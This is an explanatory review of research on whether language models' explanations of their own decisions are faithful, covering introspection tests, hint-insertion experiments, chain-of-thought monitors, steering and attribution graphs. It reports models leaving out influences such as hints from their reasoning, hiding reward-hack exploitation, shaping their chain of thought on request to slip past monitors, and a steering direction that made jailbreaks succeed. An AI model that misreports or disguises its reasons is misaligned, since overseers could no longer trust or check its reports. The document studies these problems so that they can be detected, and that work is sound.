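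The 61.0% is difficult to interpret on its own because it includes choices that the formula predicted wrongly. In those cases, the formula's top factor favoured the option the model rejected, so a model that named a reason for its actual choice could not match that factor. If all the matches came from choices the formula predicted correctly, the match rate for those choices was about 76%.

But naming the factor after the choice also makes the task easier. Someone who knew only the choice could pick at random from the attributes on which the chosen option was better. If all combinations of levels were equally likely, this guesser would match the formula roughly 60% of the time or more, because an option often had only one or two advantages. The models' answers therefore seem to contain some information beyond the choice itself, but not much.

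Some of the mismatches occur because two factors contributed almost equally. Suppose safety adds 1.2 to the log-odds of a recommendation and the quality of the evidence adds 1.1. The formula ranks safety first, but an assistant that names the evidence is hardly wrong. Freedman and Toni sorted the cases by the gap between the two largest contributions to the option the model chose. The named factor differed from the fitted one 42.0% of the time in the quarter of cases with the smallest gaps and 11.0% of the time in the quarter with the largest.

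When the stated and fitted factors differed, Freedman and Toni removed each in turn and ran the model again to see which mattered more. They had 314 such cases, from three of the smaller models answering without reasoning. Removing the fitted factor changed the choice in 59.2% of them, and removing the stated factor changed it in 36.0%. When they instead set both options to "medium" on the factor, the choice changed in 59.6% and 30.6% of cases, respectively.

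Some of these choices would have changed anyway. Across the wider study, when the same problem was posed twice, with either a different layout or an identical prompt, the two choices matched only 73.3% of the time. This noise affects both removal figures, so it doesn't explain the 23-point difference between them, but it does make the 36.0% figure weak evidence that the stated factor had much influence.

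Accuracy also varied widely between models, so a hospital would have to test its own assistant. GPT-5-mini with reasoning named the fitted factor in 85.2% of policy choices, while GPT-5-nano without reasoning did so in 36.8% of software choices. Reasoning improved the match for three of the four model families in every kind of choice. It lowered the match for the fourth, Ministral, but the formula also became worse at predicting Ministral's choices.

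### How well people do

The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in 1977 that people are largely unaware of what drives their choices and make up plausible explanations afterwards. Morris, Carlson and colleagues found more self-knowledge in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (2025). Participants made 100 choices between homes or films with nine attributes, then reported how much weight they had given each attribute. The average correlation between a person's reported weights and the weights fitted to their choices was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes, and 0.57 for films. Decision scientists had predicted an average of 0.44 for homes.

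Individual results ranged from nearly perfect to worse than chance, and people who rated themselves as more insightful were not reliably more accurate. The trained GPT-4o models, at 0.74 and 0.75, fall within the range of the human averages. The comparison is loose because people could remember their choices when they reported their weights, and about half of those choosing homes relied on a single attribute, which is easy to report.

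Morris and colleagues checked whether participants were only inferring their weights from their choices. They showed each person's choices to an observer and paid the observer for accuracy. The observers' average correlation was lower than the participants' by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films. People therefore seem to know something about their decisions that an observer who sees the same choices does not.

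### Comparing a model with an outside observer

*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) applies the observer test to models too. It proposes that a model's report is evidence of introspection only if it is more reliable than what a third party could work out with the same amount of computation or less.

Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) used the removal format in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*. They gave Qwen3-8B multiple-choice questions with a hint such as "Hint: A" at the end, then recorded whether and how its answer changed without the hint. They trained Llama-3.1-8B and a copy of Qwen3-8B to predict these results. The Qwen copy was exactly right 83.4% of the time and Llama 58.1%. Qwen3-8B without this training was right only 8.9% of the time. It predicted a change in 8.6% of cases, although about half the answers changed. Training therefore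 turned useless reports into fairly accurate ones, and explaining its own kind of model gave Qwen a large advantage over Llama.

Other claims of self-knowledge have failed this comparison. In one experiment, models had to predict how strongly they would favour a fact learned in training over a false statement in the prompt. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, trained a simple classifier on the names in each question, such as "France" and "Rome", without access to the rest of the prompt or the model's later processing. The classifier was right 50% to 57% of the time, compared with 42% to 54% for the models. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the overall evidence for privileged access as mixed.

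### Reports that bypass the decision

Even a report that is more accurate than any observer's estimate may have no causal connection to the decision process. In Plunkett and colleagues' experiment, training on Macbeth's choices could have separately taught the model to choose low ceilings and to describe Macbeth as someone who likes low ceilings. Morris and Plunkett (2025) call this "causal bypassing" in *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing*. Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't rule it out.

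The distinction matters when a model's behaviour changes. Suppose the hospital's assistant has learned to describe itself as putting safety first, and a later update makes its recommendations favour shorter stays. A stored description would still put safety first and so be wrong, whereas a report that depends on the process behind the recommendations should change with them.

Singh and colleagues set a stricter condition for introspection, requiring the model to represent its own internal states as well as use them. To measure how much weight the model gave each factor, the hospital only needs the model's report to change when its decision process does.

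Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, looked for this dependence by repeating the random-weights experiment with open models. They trained Qwen3-32B only on choices and tested it along the way:

| Training step | Correlation of choices with the random weights | Correlation of reports with the weights behind the choices |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.82 | 0.25 |
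| 3,000 | 0.92 | 0.83 |

The model's reports became accurate only long after it had learned to choose well. An investigator who took its good choices at the first checkpoint as a sign of good self-knowledge would have been badly misled. Versions with 4 and 8 billion parameters also learned to choose well, but their reports ended up negatively correlated with the weights they actually gave the factors, which nobody has explained. Gemma-4 31B gave accurate reports without the long delay.

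The researchers then compared 32 models that reported accurately with 32 that didn't. They estimated which parts of the learned preferences mattered for choosing and which mattered for reporting in each model. The average similarity between the two patterns was 0.34 for the accurate models and 0.08 for the others, on a scale where 1 means proportional patterns. This suggests that accurate reports draw more on the mechanisms that produce the choices. But the groups overlap, so the score isn't enough to establish that any one model reports accurately, and a model with a low score could still report accurately through a separate mechanism.

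### Keeping reports up to date

Training a model to explain itself can also change its behaviour, in which case the explanations it learned from describe an earlier version of the model. Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) found in *Introspective Coupling* that the model's own explanations can still fit its new behaviour. They trained Qwen3-8B on explanations of its original behaviour and penalised it for departing from that behaviour, but it still changed somewhat. When the old and new behaviour called for different explanations, the model's explanation fitted the new behaviour 79% of the time for questions with hints, 82% for moral judgements of Reddit posts and 63% for refusals.

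Without the penalty, the explanations fitted the old behaviour better. Guo and colleagues suspected that the training explanations had to stay close enough to the model's current behaviour. When they controlled this closeness directly, the effect appeared once about 70% of the explanations were correct for the current model, and accuracy collapsed at 60% or below. That threshold may not apply elsewhere, because explanations taken from a Llama model still produced the effect even though they agreed with Qwen's original ones only 53% of the time. An experiment with different learning rates also gave evidence against the proposed cause.

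The model could also report on behaviour it had learned separately. Guo and colleagues taught it answers to nonsense questions without explanations, and it then correctly predicted the effect of removing the hint for 90.5% of those questions. Tests inside the network were consistent with this result. Changes to internal activity that shifted the model's answers also shifted its explanations, with a correlation of 0.89, compared with 0.53 for the model trained without the penalty. But each model learned to explain only one type of cue, so nobody knows whether a model trained to explain hints could report how much it relies on clinical trials.

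Without such training, a model may contain the relevant information but not express it in its answers. In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, Ferrara (2026) altered the internal activity of eight open-weight models and asked them whether anything had changed, and their answers were no better than chance. In two of the models, a simple classifier reading the same internal activity detected the change 75% and 95.8% of the time, and a model trained to report such changes was almost always right. An artificial disturbance is very different from a preference for one treatment, but the result gives reason to doubt that a model can report whatever its network contains.

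The hospital probably can't retrain a closed model, but it can test the removal format on past cases. It would ask the assistant, in fresh conversations, whether its recommendation would change without the trial, then remove the trial and check. It should score cases where the recommendation changes separately from cases where it doesn't. If removing the trial changes only 20% of recommendations, an assistant that always answers "no" will be right 80% of the time but miss every case where the trial was decisive.

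## Testing the reasons a model writes out

An explanation in ordinary prose is harder to check than a score or a yes-or-no answer, because it can mention some factors, leave out others and link them in any way. Suppose the hospital's assistant recommends treatment B and writes that the trial was larger than the studies behind the guideline. A doctor can easily check that claim, but finding out whether the trial's size affected the recommendation requires changing the size given to the assistant and running it again.

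### Reasons before and after the answer

A model writes its chain of thought before its answer and computes the answer partly from that text, so the chain of thought can change the decision. An explanation requested afterwards comes too late for that. The model writes it from text that already includes the answer, and can therefore argue for whichever treatment it has just named.

*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (Cheah, Siegel and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes causal faithfulness (the decision depends on the written reasons) from explanatory faithfulness (the reasons reflect how the model decided). Only reasons written before the answer can have causal faithfulness. To test for it, investigators cut the reasoning short or insert a mistake, then let the model finish and see whether its answer changes. If the assistant recommends B after one sentence of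 reasoning and still does after twenty, the other nineteen probably made little difference.

*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews research suggesting that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to perform the task, but that models often keep writing long after they have settled on an answer. The same reasoning can also lead to opposite answers. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) looked at cases where a model gave opposite answers to the same question under two conditions. Excluding the part that attributed the answer, the two chains of thought were 96% as similar as in cases where the answers agreed. GPT-4o was the only model whose reasoning clearly changed along with its answer.

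Asking for reasons can also change the decision. If the model is asked to reason first, its answer depends on the reasoning it writes. Even a request to explain afterwards can affect the choice if it is already in the prompt. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which asking for explanations made models less accurate. If the hospital's assistant normally recommends B 70% of the time but only 58% of the time when told to justify itself, the justifications are for a different set of decisions from the ones it normally makes. The hospital can avoid this by running the assistant exactly as doctors use it and asking for reasons in a later message.

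Reasoning before deciding doesn't necessarily improve a model's decision. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) tested four models with and without reasoning. In both modes, the models relied on sources with impossible statistics about as much as on sources with valid ones.

### Inserting a hint

The most common test of explanatory faithfulness adds something to the prompt that shouldn't affect the answer:

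1. Run the assistant on a case and record its recommendation.
2. Add a remark, such as "The patient's brother thinks B is better", and run it again.
3. Check whether the recommendation changed.
4. Check whether the explanation mentions the brother's opinion.

Each version needs more than one run because the assistant's recommendation can vary between runs. If it recommends B with probability 0.70, two runs of the same prompt will disagree 42% of the time. Suppose the hospital has 200 cases and runs each version of each case 50 times. It counts a recommendation as changed if the share of runs recommending B rises by at least 30 percentage points, which exceeds the margin of error of about 20 points. It counts the remark as mentioned if most of the explanations refer to it.

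| | Mentioned | Not mentioned | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation changed | 24 | 36 | 60 |
| Recommendation unchanged | 28 | 112 | 140 |

The explanations mention the brother in 40% of the cases where his opinion mattered and in 20% of those where it didn't. The phi coefficient combines all four counts into one correlation:

φ = (24 × 112 − 36 × 28) / √(60 × 140 × 52 × 148) = 0.21.

A phi of 1 would mean that the explanations mention the brother exactly when his opinion changes the recommendation. Cheah and colleagues point out that many tests count only the cases in the top row. An assistant that mentioned the brother every time would score 100% on such a test, although its explanations would not show when his opinion affected the recommendation.

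### Results from 2023 to 2026

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) traces the method to *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023). Turpin and colleagues added biasing features to prompts, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert, and found that these features systematically swayed models that never mentioned them in their reasoning.

*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) tested reasoning models with six kinds of hint. When a hint had influenced the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Models that had learned through reinforcement learning to exploit hints for reward mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

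Young tested 12 open-weight reasoning models on 498 multiple-choice questions, using the same six kinds of hint, each pointing to a wrong answer. In 10,276 cases, a model switched to that answer after receiving a text hint. The share of these cases in which the model acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size explained very little of the difference. Young set the temperature to zero to limit chance switches, but ran each version of a question only once, so some of the switches may still be chance.

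The rates depend heavily on who or what judges the reasoning. Young had Claude Sonnet 4 decide whether the reasoning relied on the hint. A second method accepted any matching phrase, such as "the professor believes", and sent only unmatched cases to a panel of three models.

| Hint | Acknowledged, according to Claude | Acknowledged, according to the second method |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
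| A Stanford professor believes it | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| A tag in the prompt gives it as the answer key | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects it | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone took it from the answer key without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |

A model might write that the professor favours C, work through the question at length and then choose C. Phrase matching counts this as an acknowledgement, but a stricter judge may not. Differences in judging may partly explain why DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's study and 39% in the 2025 study, although Young's hints were also more explicit and the model may have changed between the two.

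Anyone who reads only a model's final answer will miss most acknowledgements of a hint. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which hints had influenced 12 open-weight models. The hint appeared only in the reasoning in 55.4% of cases, only in the answer in 0.5% and in neither in 11.8%. That leaves 32.3% with the hint in both, so the answer alone revealed it in about a third of cases.

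Laboratories now run similar tests on their own models. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) had a second model, called a monitor, read the reasoning and judge whether a hint or other change had influenced the answer. Longer reasoning generally made the monitor's task easier. Asking the model follow-up questions, such as whether it had used the hint, also helped, but the reasoning these questions prompted was more useful than the replies. A hospital that sees only the replies would therefore gain less from asking such questions.

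OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra's reasoning is generally less informative than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, mostly because it is shorter. The report's scores combine the share of influenced answers that a monitor catches with the share of uninfluenced answers that it clears, so a monitor can't score well by flagging everything. In one set of tests, adding a patient's opinion to a health question shifted Astra's answers, but Astra's reasoning gave what looked like an independent rationale, even when the reasoning was long. Astra cited the opinion in its final answers more often than Sol did, so an investigator should check both Astra's reasoning and its final answers.

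Astra is also better at shaping its reasoning on request. When told to follow a rule in its chain of thought, such as avoiding certain words, it succeeded in 60.9% of chains between 750 and 1,250 tokens long, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for GPT-5.5. The test measured what the models could do when instructed, so it is not evidence that Astra disguises its reasons in ordinary use. However, the results give investigators less reason to assume that a model cannot disguise its reasons.

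### Changing a whole concept

An inserted hint tests only whether a model discloses influences that the investigator planted. To test a model's explanation of an ordinary decision, the investigator has to change something already in the case, such as a patient's age.

In an example from *Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025), GPT-3.5 compared two applicants for a nursing job. It chose a 26-year-old woman over a 54-year-old man 74% of the time. When the researchers swapped the applicants' genders and changed nothing else, it chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations cited age, skills and personality, but never gender.

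Their full method has four steps:

1. A language model lists the concepts in a question, such as age, symptoms and test results.
2. It rewrites the question several times, changing or removing one concept each time.
3. The tested model answers every version 50 times and explains each answer.
4. The researchers compare each concept's measured effect with how often the explanations cite it as a reason.

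They measure the effect by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero if the answer probabilities stay the same and grows as they move apart:

effect = Σ p′(y) · ln[p′(y) / p(y)],

where p(y) is the probability of answer y to the original question and p′(y) its probability after the change. For the earlier removals from the hospital's prompt, this gives an effect of 0.34 for the trial, 0.03 for the guideline and 0.02 for the letters. Suppose the explanations cite the trial 40% of the time, the guideline 80% and the letters 90%. The correlation between effects and citations is then −0.98, so a doctor who relied on the explanations would get the importance of the documents almost exactly backwards.

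On 30 medical exam questions, the correlation was 0.50 for GPT-3.5, 0.34 for GPT-4o and 0.30 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with margins of error too wide to rank the models. One question described a 19-year-old cheerleader who had collapsed, denied being underweight and refused food. Her mental state on arrival had the largest effect on Claude's choice of treatment, at 0.32, but Claude's explanations never mentioned it. They always mentioned her vital signs, which had an effect of 0.07.

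The models tested are old. The method also assumes that the rewriting model can change one concept without disturbing the others, and Matton and colleagues acknowledge that this sometimes fails when concepts are correlated. If a rewrite makes the patient 84 but leaves her on a cheerleading team, the test would measure the tested model's reaction to an odd case as well as to her age.

### Predicting the answer to a changed case

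A good explanation should also help a reader predict what the model will do next. If the assistant says it chose B because the patient is over 80, a doctor should expect a different recommendation for a similar patient aged 50.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested this with 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The models answered yes-or-no questions based on real records, for example about whether a patient had heart disease, as well as moral dilemmas. Five other models then predicted each model's answer to a similar case that differed in one or two features. They did this once knowing only the original answer, and once with the explanation as well. The measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

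gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

If readers predict the hospital assistant correctly 70% of the time without its explanations and 79% with them, the gain is 0.09/0.30, or 30% of the possible improvement. The actual gains ranged from 11% to 37% across models, so every model's explanations helped on average. The gain was largest for questions about diabetes (42.8%) and smallest for moral dilemmas (6.0%).

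Some explanations made prediction worse. Between 5% and 15% of them, depending on the model, led all five readers to the wrong prediction. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue towards four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it would not take active measures when the numbers were equal. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve, although the numbers were still equal.

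A model's own explanations also gave a gain 1.7 to 4.3 points higher than explanations from other models that had given the same answer. Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence that models have some special knowledge of their own decisions. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) found no such advantage in models trained to predict the effects of changing a prompt. After the same training on data about one model's behaviour, other models predicted that behaviour as well as the model itself did.

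### The dispute over the tests

Herrewijnen and colleagues argued in July 2026 that existing faithfulness tests don't suit language models' explanations of themselves. Many of the tests compare a model's output before and after a change to the input, and they raise three main objections to this:

- Outputs and explanations vary between runs of the same prompt, so a difference may be chance.
- Trivial edits, such as removing a comma, can change an answer.
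- A model may ignore the input and rely on what it learned in training, so removing a part of the input may change nothing.

Repeated sampling answers much of the objection about chance. Mayne and colleagues ran two of their models many times on each changed case and calculated the gain a perfect reader would get by always predicting the most likely answer. This maximum was 77.8% for Qwen3-32B and 91.0% for Gemma-3-27B. The measured gains were 35.6% and 34.9%, so randomness did not cause most of the shortfall.

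Changing even a comma in a prompt may shift a model's responses in the same way every time, so more runs won't rule out such effects. The investigator also needs control edits that preserve the prompt's meaning, and should credit a factor only with the change beyond what those edits cause. Karvonen and colleagues took a similar precaution when they tested possible causes of unexpected behaviour collected from real conversations. They edited the prompts, sampled 30 responses to each version, and excluded edits that changed several things at once and behaviour that shifted with any small rewording. In one remaining case, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. After the researchers renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it did so in 1 of 30.

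The objection about training partly supports the tests. If the assistant says it chose B because of the trial but would have recommended B just as often without it, the explanation is wrong about what the recommendation depended on. Herrewijnen and colleagues accept that such a result can be evidence of unfaithfulness. Their objections are strong reasons to distrust a test that uses single runs and crude deletions, but much weaker reasons to distrust tests that use repeated runs, realistic changes and controls.

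### Training for faithful explanations

Also in July 2026, Cheah and colleagues turned the insertion test into a training method. They added either a random word or a user's opinion to questions and recorded whether it changed the answers of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. The models then explained their answers, and reinforcement learning rewarded each explanation for mentioning the addition if it had changed the answer, or for leaving it out if it hadn't. The addition had changed the answer in half the training cases, so a model that always mentioned it, or never did, would earn the reward only half the time.

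For random words, phi rose from near zero to 0.54 for Llama and 0.40 for Qwen. If the explanations mentioned the word half the time, a phi of 0.54 would mean they were right about whether to mention it in 77% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing. The improvement carried over to new sets of questions. Training the models only to answer yes or no on whether the word had mattered made them better at detecting its influence, but their explanations still did not mention it.

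The gains have several limits. Training on random words raised Llama's phi for users' opinions to only 0.18, and Qwen showed no similar transfer. The explanations also became shorter, which could leave a doctor with less to check. Most importantly, before training, the researchers recorded which additions mattered, and they never updated those records. If training changed the models' decisions, some explanations may describe decisions the models no longer make. Cheah and colleagues acknowledge that part of the improvement could come from the models' decisions moving closer to the old records.

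Karvonen and colleagues trained models on a much wider range of causes. After training, a Qwen model with 397 billion parameters was right 68% of the time, up from 59%, about whether a hint had driven its answer, but an 8-billion-parameter model didn't improve. On other behaviour, the trained models' explanations helped weaker readers predict what the models would do but misled stronger readers, because the explanations made confident, specific claims that were often wrong. Training models to answer yes or no about a particular change to the prompt worked more reliably.

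### What an omission proves

In the hospital's 36 cases of unmentioned influence, the brother's opinion changed the recommendation, and a doctor could not have learned this from the explanation. This shows that the explanation is incomplete, but not that the assistant concealed anything. Showing concealment would require evidence that the assistant had represented the influence and withheld it. Measurements inside the network are better suited to finding that evidence.

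Even when a model omits something that influenced its answer, the reasons it states may also have had an effect. Matton and colleagues asked models which of two volunteers at a bake sale, a rich man or a low-income man, was generally incompetent. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o almost always declined to choose and explained that the question was ambiguous. When the researchers removed the mention of the men's wealth, the question was just as ambiguous, but both models often picked the man who had asked for help. The mention of wealth evidently contributed to the original answers, and ambiguity may have contributed too.

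An incomplete explanation can still contain a good argument. If the assistant writes that the trial included patients over 80, a doctor can check the trial, regardless of why the assistant wrote it. But a fluent explanation may persuade a doctor who doesn't check it. Herrewijnen and colleagues cite studies in which people found models' explanations convincing even when the answers were wrong. They suggest having the model set out the evidence for and against each diagnosis and leaving the decision to the doctor.

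## Measuring influence inside the network

The methods described so far compare a model's inputs with its outputs. If the hospital's assistant gives the same answer whether a claim comes from the health ministry or a forum user, these methods show that the source had no influence, but not why. The network may not represent the ministry as more reliable, or it may represent this but not use it when choosing an answer. Asking the assistant is only a partial test, because a model can represent something that it doesn't report. Researchers who can read and alter the network's internal activity can test for each problem separately.

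### Activations, directions and features

A language model processes text in layers, usually several dozen. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers, called activations, for every token in the prompt. In Qwen2.5-7B, each list has 3,584 numbers. The model can use the lists of earlier tokens when it computes those of later ones, and it computes its answer from the list at the last token.

A direction is a pattern of change across the network's activations. Many concepts, such as sentiment or truth, correspond roughly to directions, so moving the activations along a concept's direction strengthens or weakens that concept. A feature is a component of the activations that responds to something recognisable, such as mentions of Texas. Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so researchers commonly train a second network to separate the activations into features.

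To find a direction for reliability, the hospital could write several hundred claims, credit each one to a reliable source and then to an unreliable one, and subtract the average activations:

v = mean(a | reliable source) − mean(a | unreliable source).

The claims should name many different sources. If they named only the ministry and the forum, v might capture just whether a name sounds official.

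### Why a probe is not enough

A probe is a simple classifier that tries to read a property from the activations. It often takes the form

P(reliable) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · a + c))),

where training sets w and c. If the probe can sort sources it hasn't seen before, the activations contain information about reliability.

However, the model may not use the information a probe finds. Suppose the activations were two numbers, with a₁ recording whether the source is reliable and a₂ recording whether its claim comes first in the prompt. If the model computes the log-odds of accepting the claim as 2 × a₂, a probe could read reliability perfectly from a₁, but changing a₁ would never change the model's choice.

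A probe may also detect something that is obvious from the text. Laubrock found that classifiers using only word frequencies could tell human-written from AI-written German texts at least as well as probes could. A probe's success therefore doesn't show that the network did any sophisticated processing.

### Steering and swapping

To test whether the model uses a direction, an investigator can add it to the activations and measure the change in the model's choices. This is steering:

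a* = a + αv,

where α sets the strength. The investigator should repeat the test with random directions of the same length, since any large disturbance may change an answer. Steering shows that the model can respond to a direction, but a strong push may exceed anything that happened in the original decision.

Swapping activations between two runs, or activation patching, avoids choosing a strength. In the hospital example, the assistant recommends B with probability 0.70 when the trial favours B and 0.10 when someone reverses the trial's result. The investigator repeats the run with the reversed trial, but overwrites the activations at the trial's tokens in one layer with those from the original run. If the probability of B rises to 0.40, then

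share restored = (swapped − recipient) / (donor − recipient) = (0.40 − 0.10) / (0.70 − 0.10) = 50%.

On the log-odds scale, the share would be 59%, so the investigator should say which scale the figure uses.

Laubrock applied the same formula to swaps between two versions of a model, OLMo 2 before and after it learned from example conversations. The task was to judge negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China." Laubrock measures performance by

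d′ = √2 · z(AUC),

where z converts a proportion into a position on a bell curve. A d′ of zero means guessing, and a negative d′ means that the model tends to rank the statements the wrong way round. The earlier version scored 0.34 and the later one 3.09. Giving the earlier version the later one's activations at the statement's tokens, in layer 12, raised its score to 2.59, which restored 82% of the difference. Swapping the tokens after the statement in the same layer restored 37%. The two shares add up to more than 100%, so they can't be read as a division of credit. A swap also shows only where a difference is present at that layer, since the network may have computed it earlier.

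### Values from training and values from a prompt

*Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (Han, Lim et al., 2025; ICML 2026) compares the values a model expresses without instructions with those a prompt tells it to express. The researchers had open models answer 26,334 opening messages from real conversations, with and without an instruction to prioritise one of Schwartz's ten values. GPT-4o-mini marked which answers expressed the value. For each condition, the researchers subtracted the average activations of the answers that didn't express the value from those of the answers that did, which gave an "intrinsic" and a "prompted" vector for each value.

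The two vectors for the same value overlapped. To find out what each contributed separately, the researchers removed the overlap and steered Qwen2.5-7B with what was left. These are the average increases in its scores for the chosen value in English:

| Vector | Questionnaire, 6-point scale | Free-form answers, 10-point scale |
|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic | 1.86 | 1.03 |
| Prompted | 2.44 | 1.12 |
| Intrinsic, overlap removed | 0.23 | 0.57 |
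| Prompted, overlap removed | 1.31 | 0.52 |

Without the overlap, the intrinsic vector lost most of its effect on the questionnaire, while the prompted vector kept more than half. In free-form answers, both kept about half, so the prompted vector's apparent advantage depends on the test format.

The researchers also looked for value neurons, whose outputs push the activations along these vectors. Amplifying neurons that push along both vectors often increased value expression more than amplifying neurons specific to one. The shared directions roughly reproduced Schwartz's circle of values. Neurons specific to intrinsic achievement responded to context, such as personal projects and overcoming setbacks, while those specific to prompted security responded more to keywords such as "threat".

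The prompted vectors differed from the intrinsic vectors in similar directions for all ten values, so much of the difference had little to do with any one value. Steering Llama-3.1-8B along the average difference made prompts designed to extract harmful answers succeed 97.2% of the time on one test set, up from 13.3%. The average difference seems to represent a general tendency to follow instructions.

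If the hospital found a direction by telling its assistant to respect patients' wishes and comparing the activations with those from an ordinary run, that direction would partly measure obedience. It would be better to compare uninstructed answers that express the value with uninstructed answers that don't. The hospital would also have to check whether steering changes the assistant's recommendation, because most of these tests measured which values the model expressed or endorsed.

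### Information that a model misreads

Some models misjudged the authorship of Laubrock's German texts even though they represented it internally. After post-training, their sensitivity (d′) fell by an average of 0.34 across six families of models with 4 to 12 billion parameters.

A lens model analysis of short chat messages, using 34 message properties as cues, helps explain the errors. The matching index G was between −0.49 and −0.61 for post-trained versions of four models, so these versions gave many valid cues weights with the wrong sign. For example, they treated long words and nouns as signs of AI authorship, although in these messages they were signs of human authorship.

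Post-training can also repair such errors. Probes perfectly separated true negated statements from false ones in all six base models, but the Apertus base model's answers had a d′ of −0.88. After training on example conversations, the model reached the highest score the test could measure.

Laubrock then changed the training data to test whether it determined how the model used the information. Adding about 2,000 correctly labelled news texts to OLMo 2's training raised its d′ on separate newspaper articles from −0.06 to 2.18, but lowered it on chat messages from 0.04 to −0.58. The results from probes on the texts' own tokens changed little. The model's answers about individual chat messages correlated at 0.68 with the scores of a probe for AI-written news, compared with 0.04 after training on random labels. The model had apparently learned to use a signal that was valid for news but misleading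 for chat. A hospital that trains its assistant to recognise reliable evidence in one specialty should therefore test it in others before relying on it there.

### A shared direction for good and true

A direction that an investigator labels "patient safety" may represent something much more general. In *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*, Lu, Song and Wang (2025) asked Qwen2.5-14B whether it supported each of 175 statements, such as "Abortion should be a legal option." They found the direction along which its activations varied most. In layer 28 of 48, this direction accounted for 26.3% of the variation and correlated at 0.89 with the model's decision to support or oppose a statement.

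Steering along it also changed whether the model judged news headlines to be positive, and shifted its choices between words such as "correct" and "incorrect" but not between "apple" and "banana". The same direction separated true from false statements about the order of letters in the alphabet. Lu and colleagues conclude that one axis represents both what is good and what is true, and they found a similar axis in all eight models they tested. The axis may represent something narrower, readiness to agree, since the model had to accept or reject something in most of the tasks. Lu and colleagues expect the axis to have little effect on a plain calculation such as 3 + 8.

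Steering also changed the reasoning that the model wrote before its answer. When steered towards the wrong answer, the model wrote that "i" comes before "h" to justify putting "ice" before "house". On debatable topics, its reasoning for the position it was steered towards was often factually correct and consistent with its conclusion. This was true in 66.7% of cases under the strongest steering towards opposition, and in 36.7% under the strongest steering towards support. A sound argument is therefore weak evidence that the model reached its conclusion through that argument.

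The hospital could check that its "safety" direction is specific to safety by steering the model along it and asking unrelated yes-or-no questions. If those answers change too, the direction probably represents general approval.

### Attribution graphs

Steering and swapping test components that an investigator has already chosen. An attribution graph looks for the components that led to one particular output token. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe the method that they developed at Anthropic:

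1. Train a substitute, built from features, for the parts of the network that process each token separately.
2. Run it on one prompt, and add error terms wherever its activity differs from the original model's.
3. Calculate how much each active feature contributes to each later one. The contribution is a · w, where a is the earlier feature's activation and w is the strength of the connection. An activation of 2 and a connection of 0.3 contribute 0.6.
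4. Remove the features that matter least. This typically leaves a tenth of them and loses about 20% of the behaviour the graph explains.
5. Label and group the remaining features, then change them in the original model to test the explanation.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applied attribution graphs to Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model completed "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", the graph included a path from Dallas to Texas to Austin. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated California ones, the model answered "Sacramento".

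The graphs leave out a lot. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and say that even their successful cases capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. In a smaller test model, the best substitute predicted the same next token as the original on only 50% of test prompts. The error terms close this gap for any one prompt, but nobody can interpret them. The graphs still have some predictive value. Ameisen and colleagues found a correlation of 0.72 between one feature's influence on another in the graph and the effect of removing the earlier feature from the original model.

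The method also takes the model's attention weights as given, so a graph doesn't show why the model drew on one token and not another, which can be the most important step. For a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, the graph traced the answer "B" to a feature active on the text after "(B)", but it did not show how the model knew that 1945 was correct. A graph of the hospital assistant's choice between A and B could likewise show that the assistant had marked B as the answer without showing what the trial contributed.

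Anthropic released tools for making these graphs in May 2025, and researchers have since tried to make them easier to produce and read. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that ordinary neurons can replace learned features, so there is no need to train a substitute. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) automates the grouping and labelling of features. It found groups of features responsible for a jailbreak that made Llama 3.1 8B give harmful advice, and showed that changing them could steer the model.

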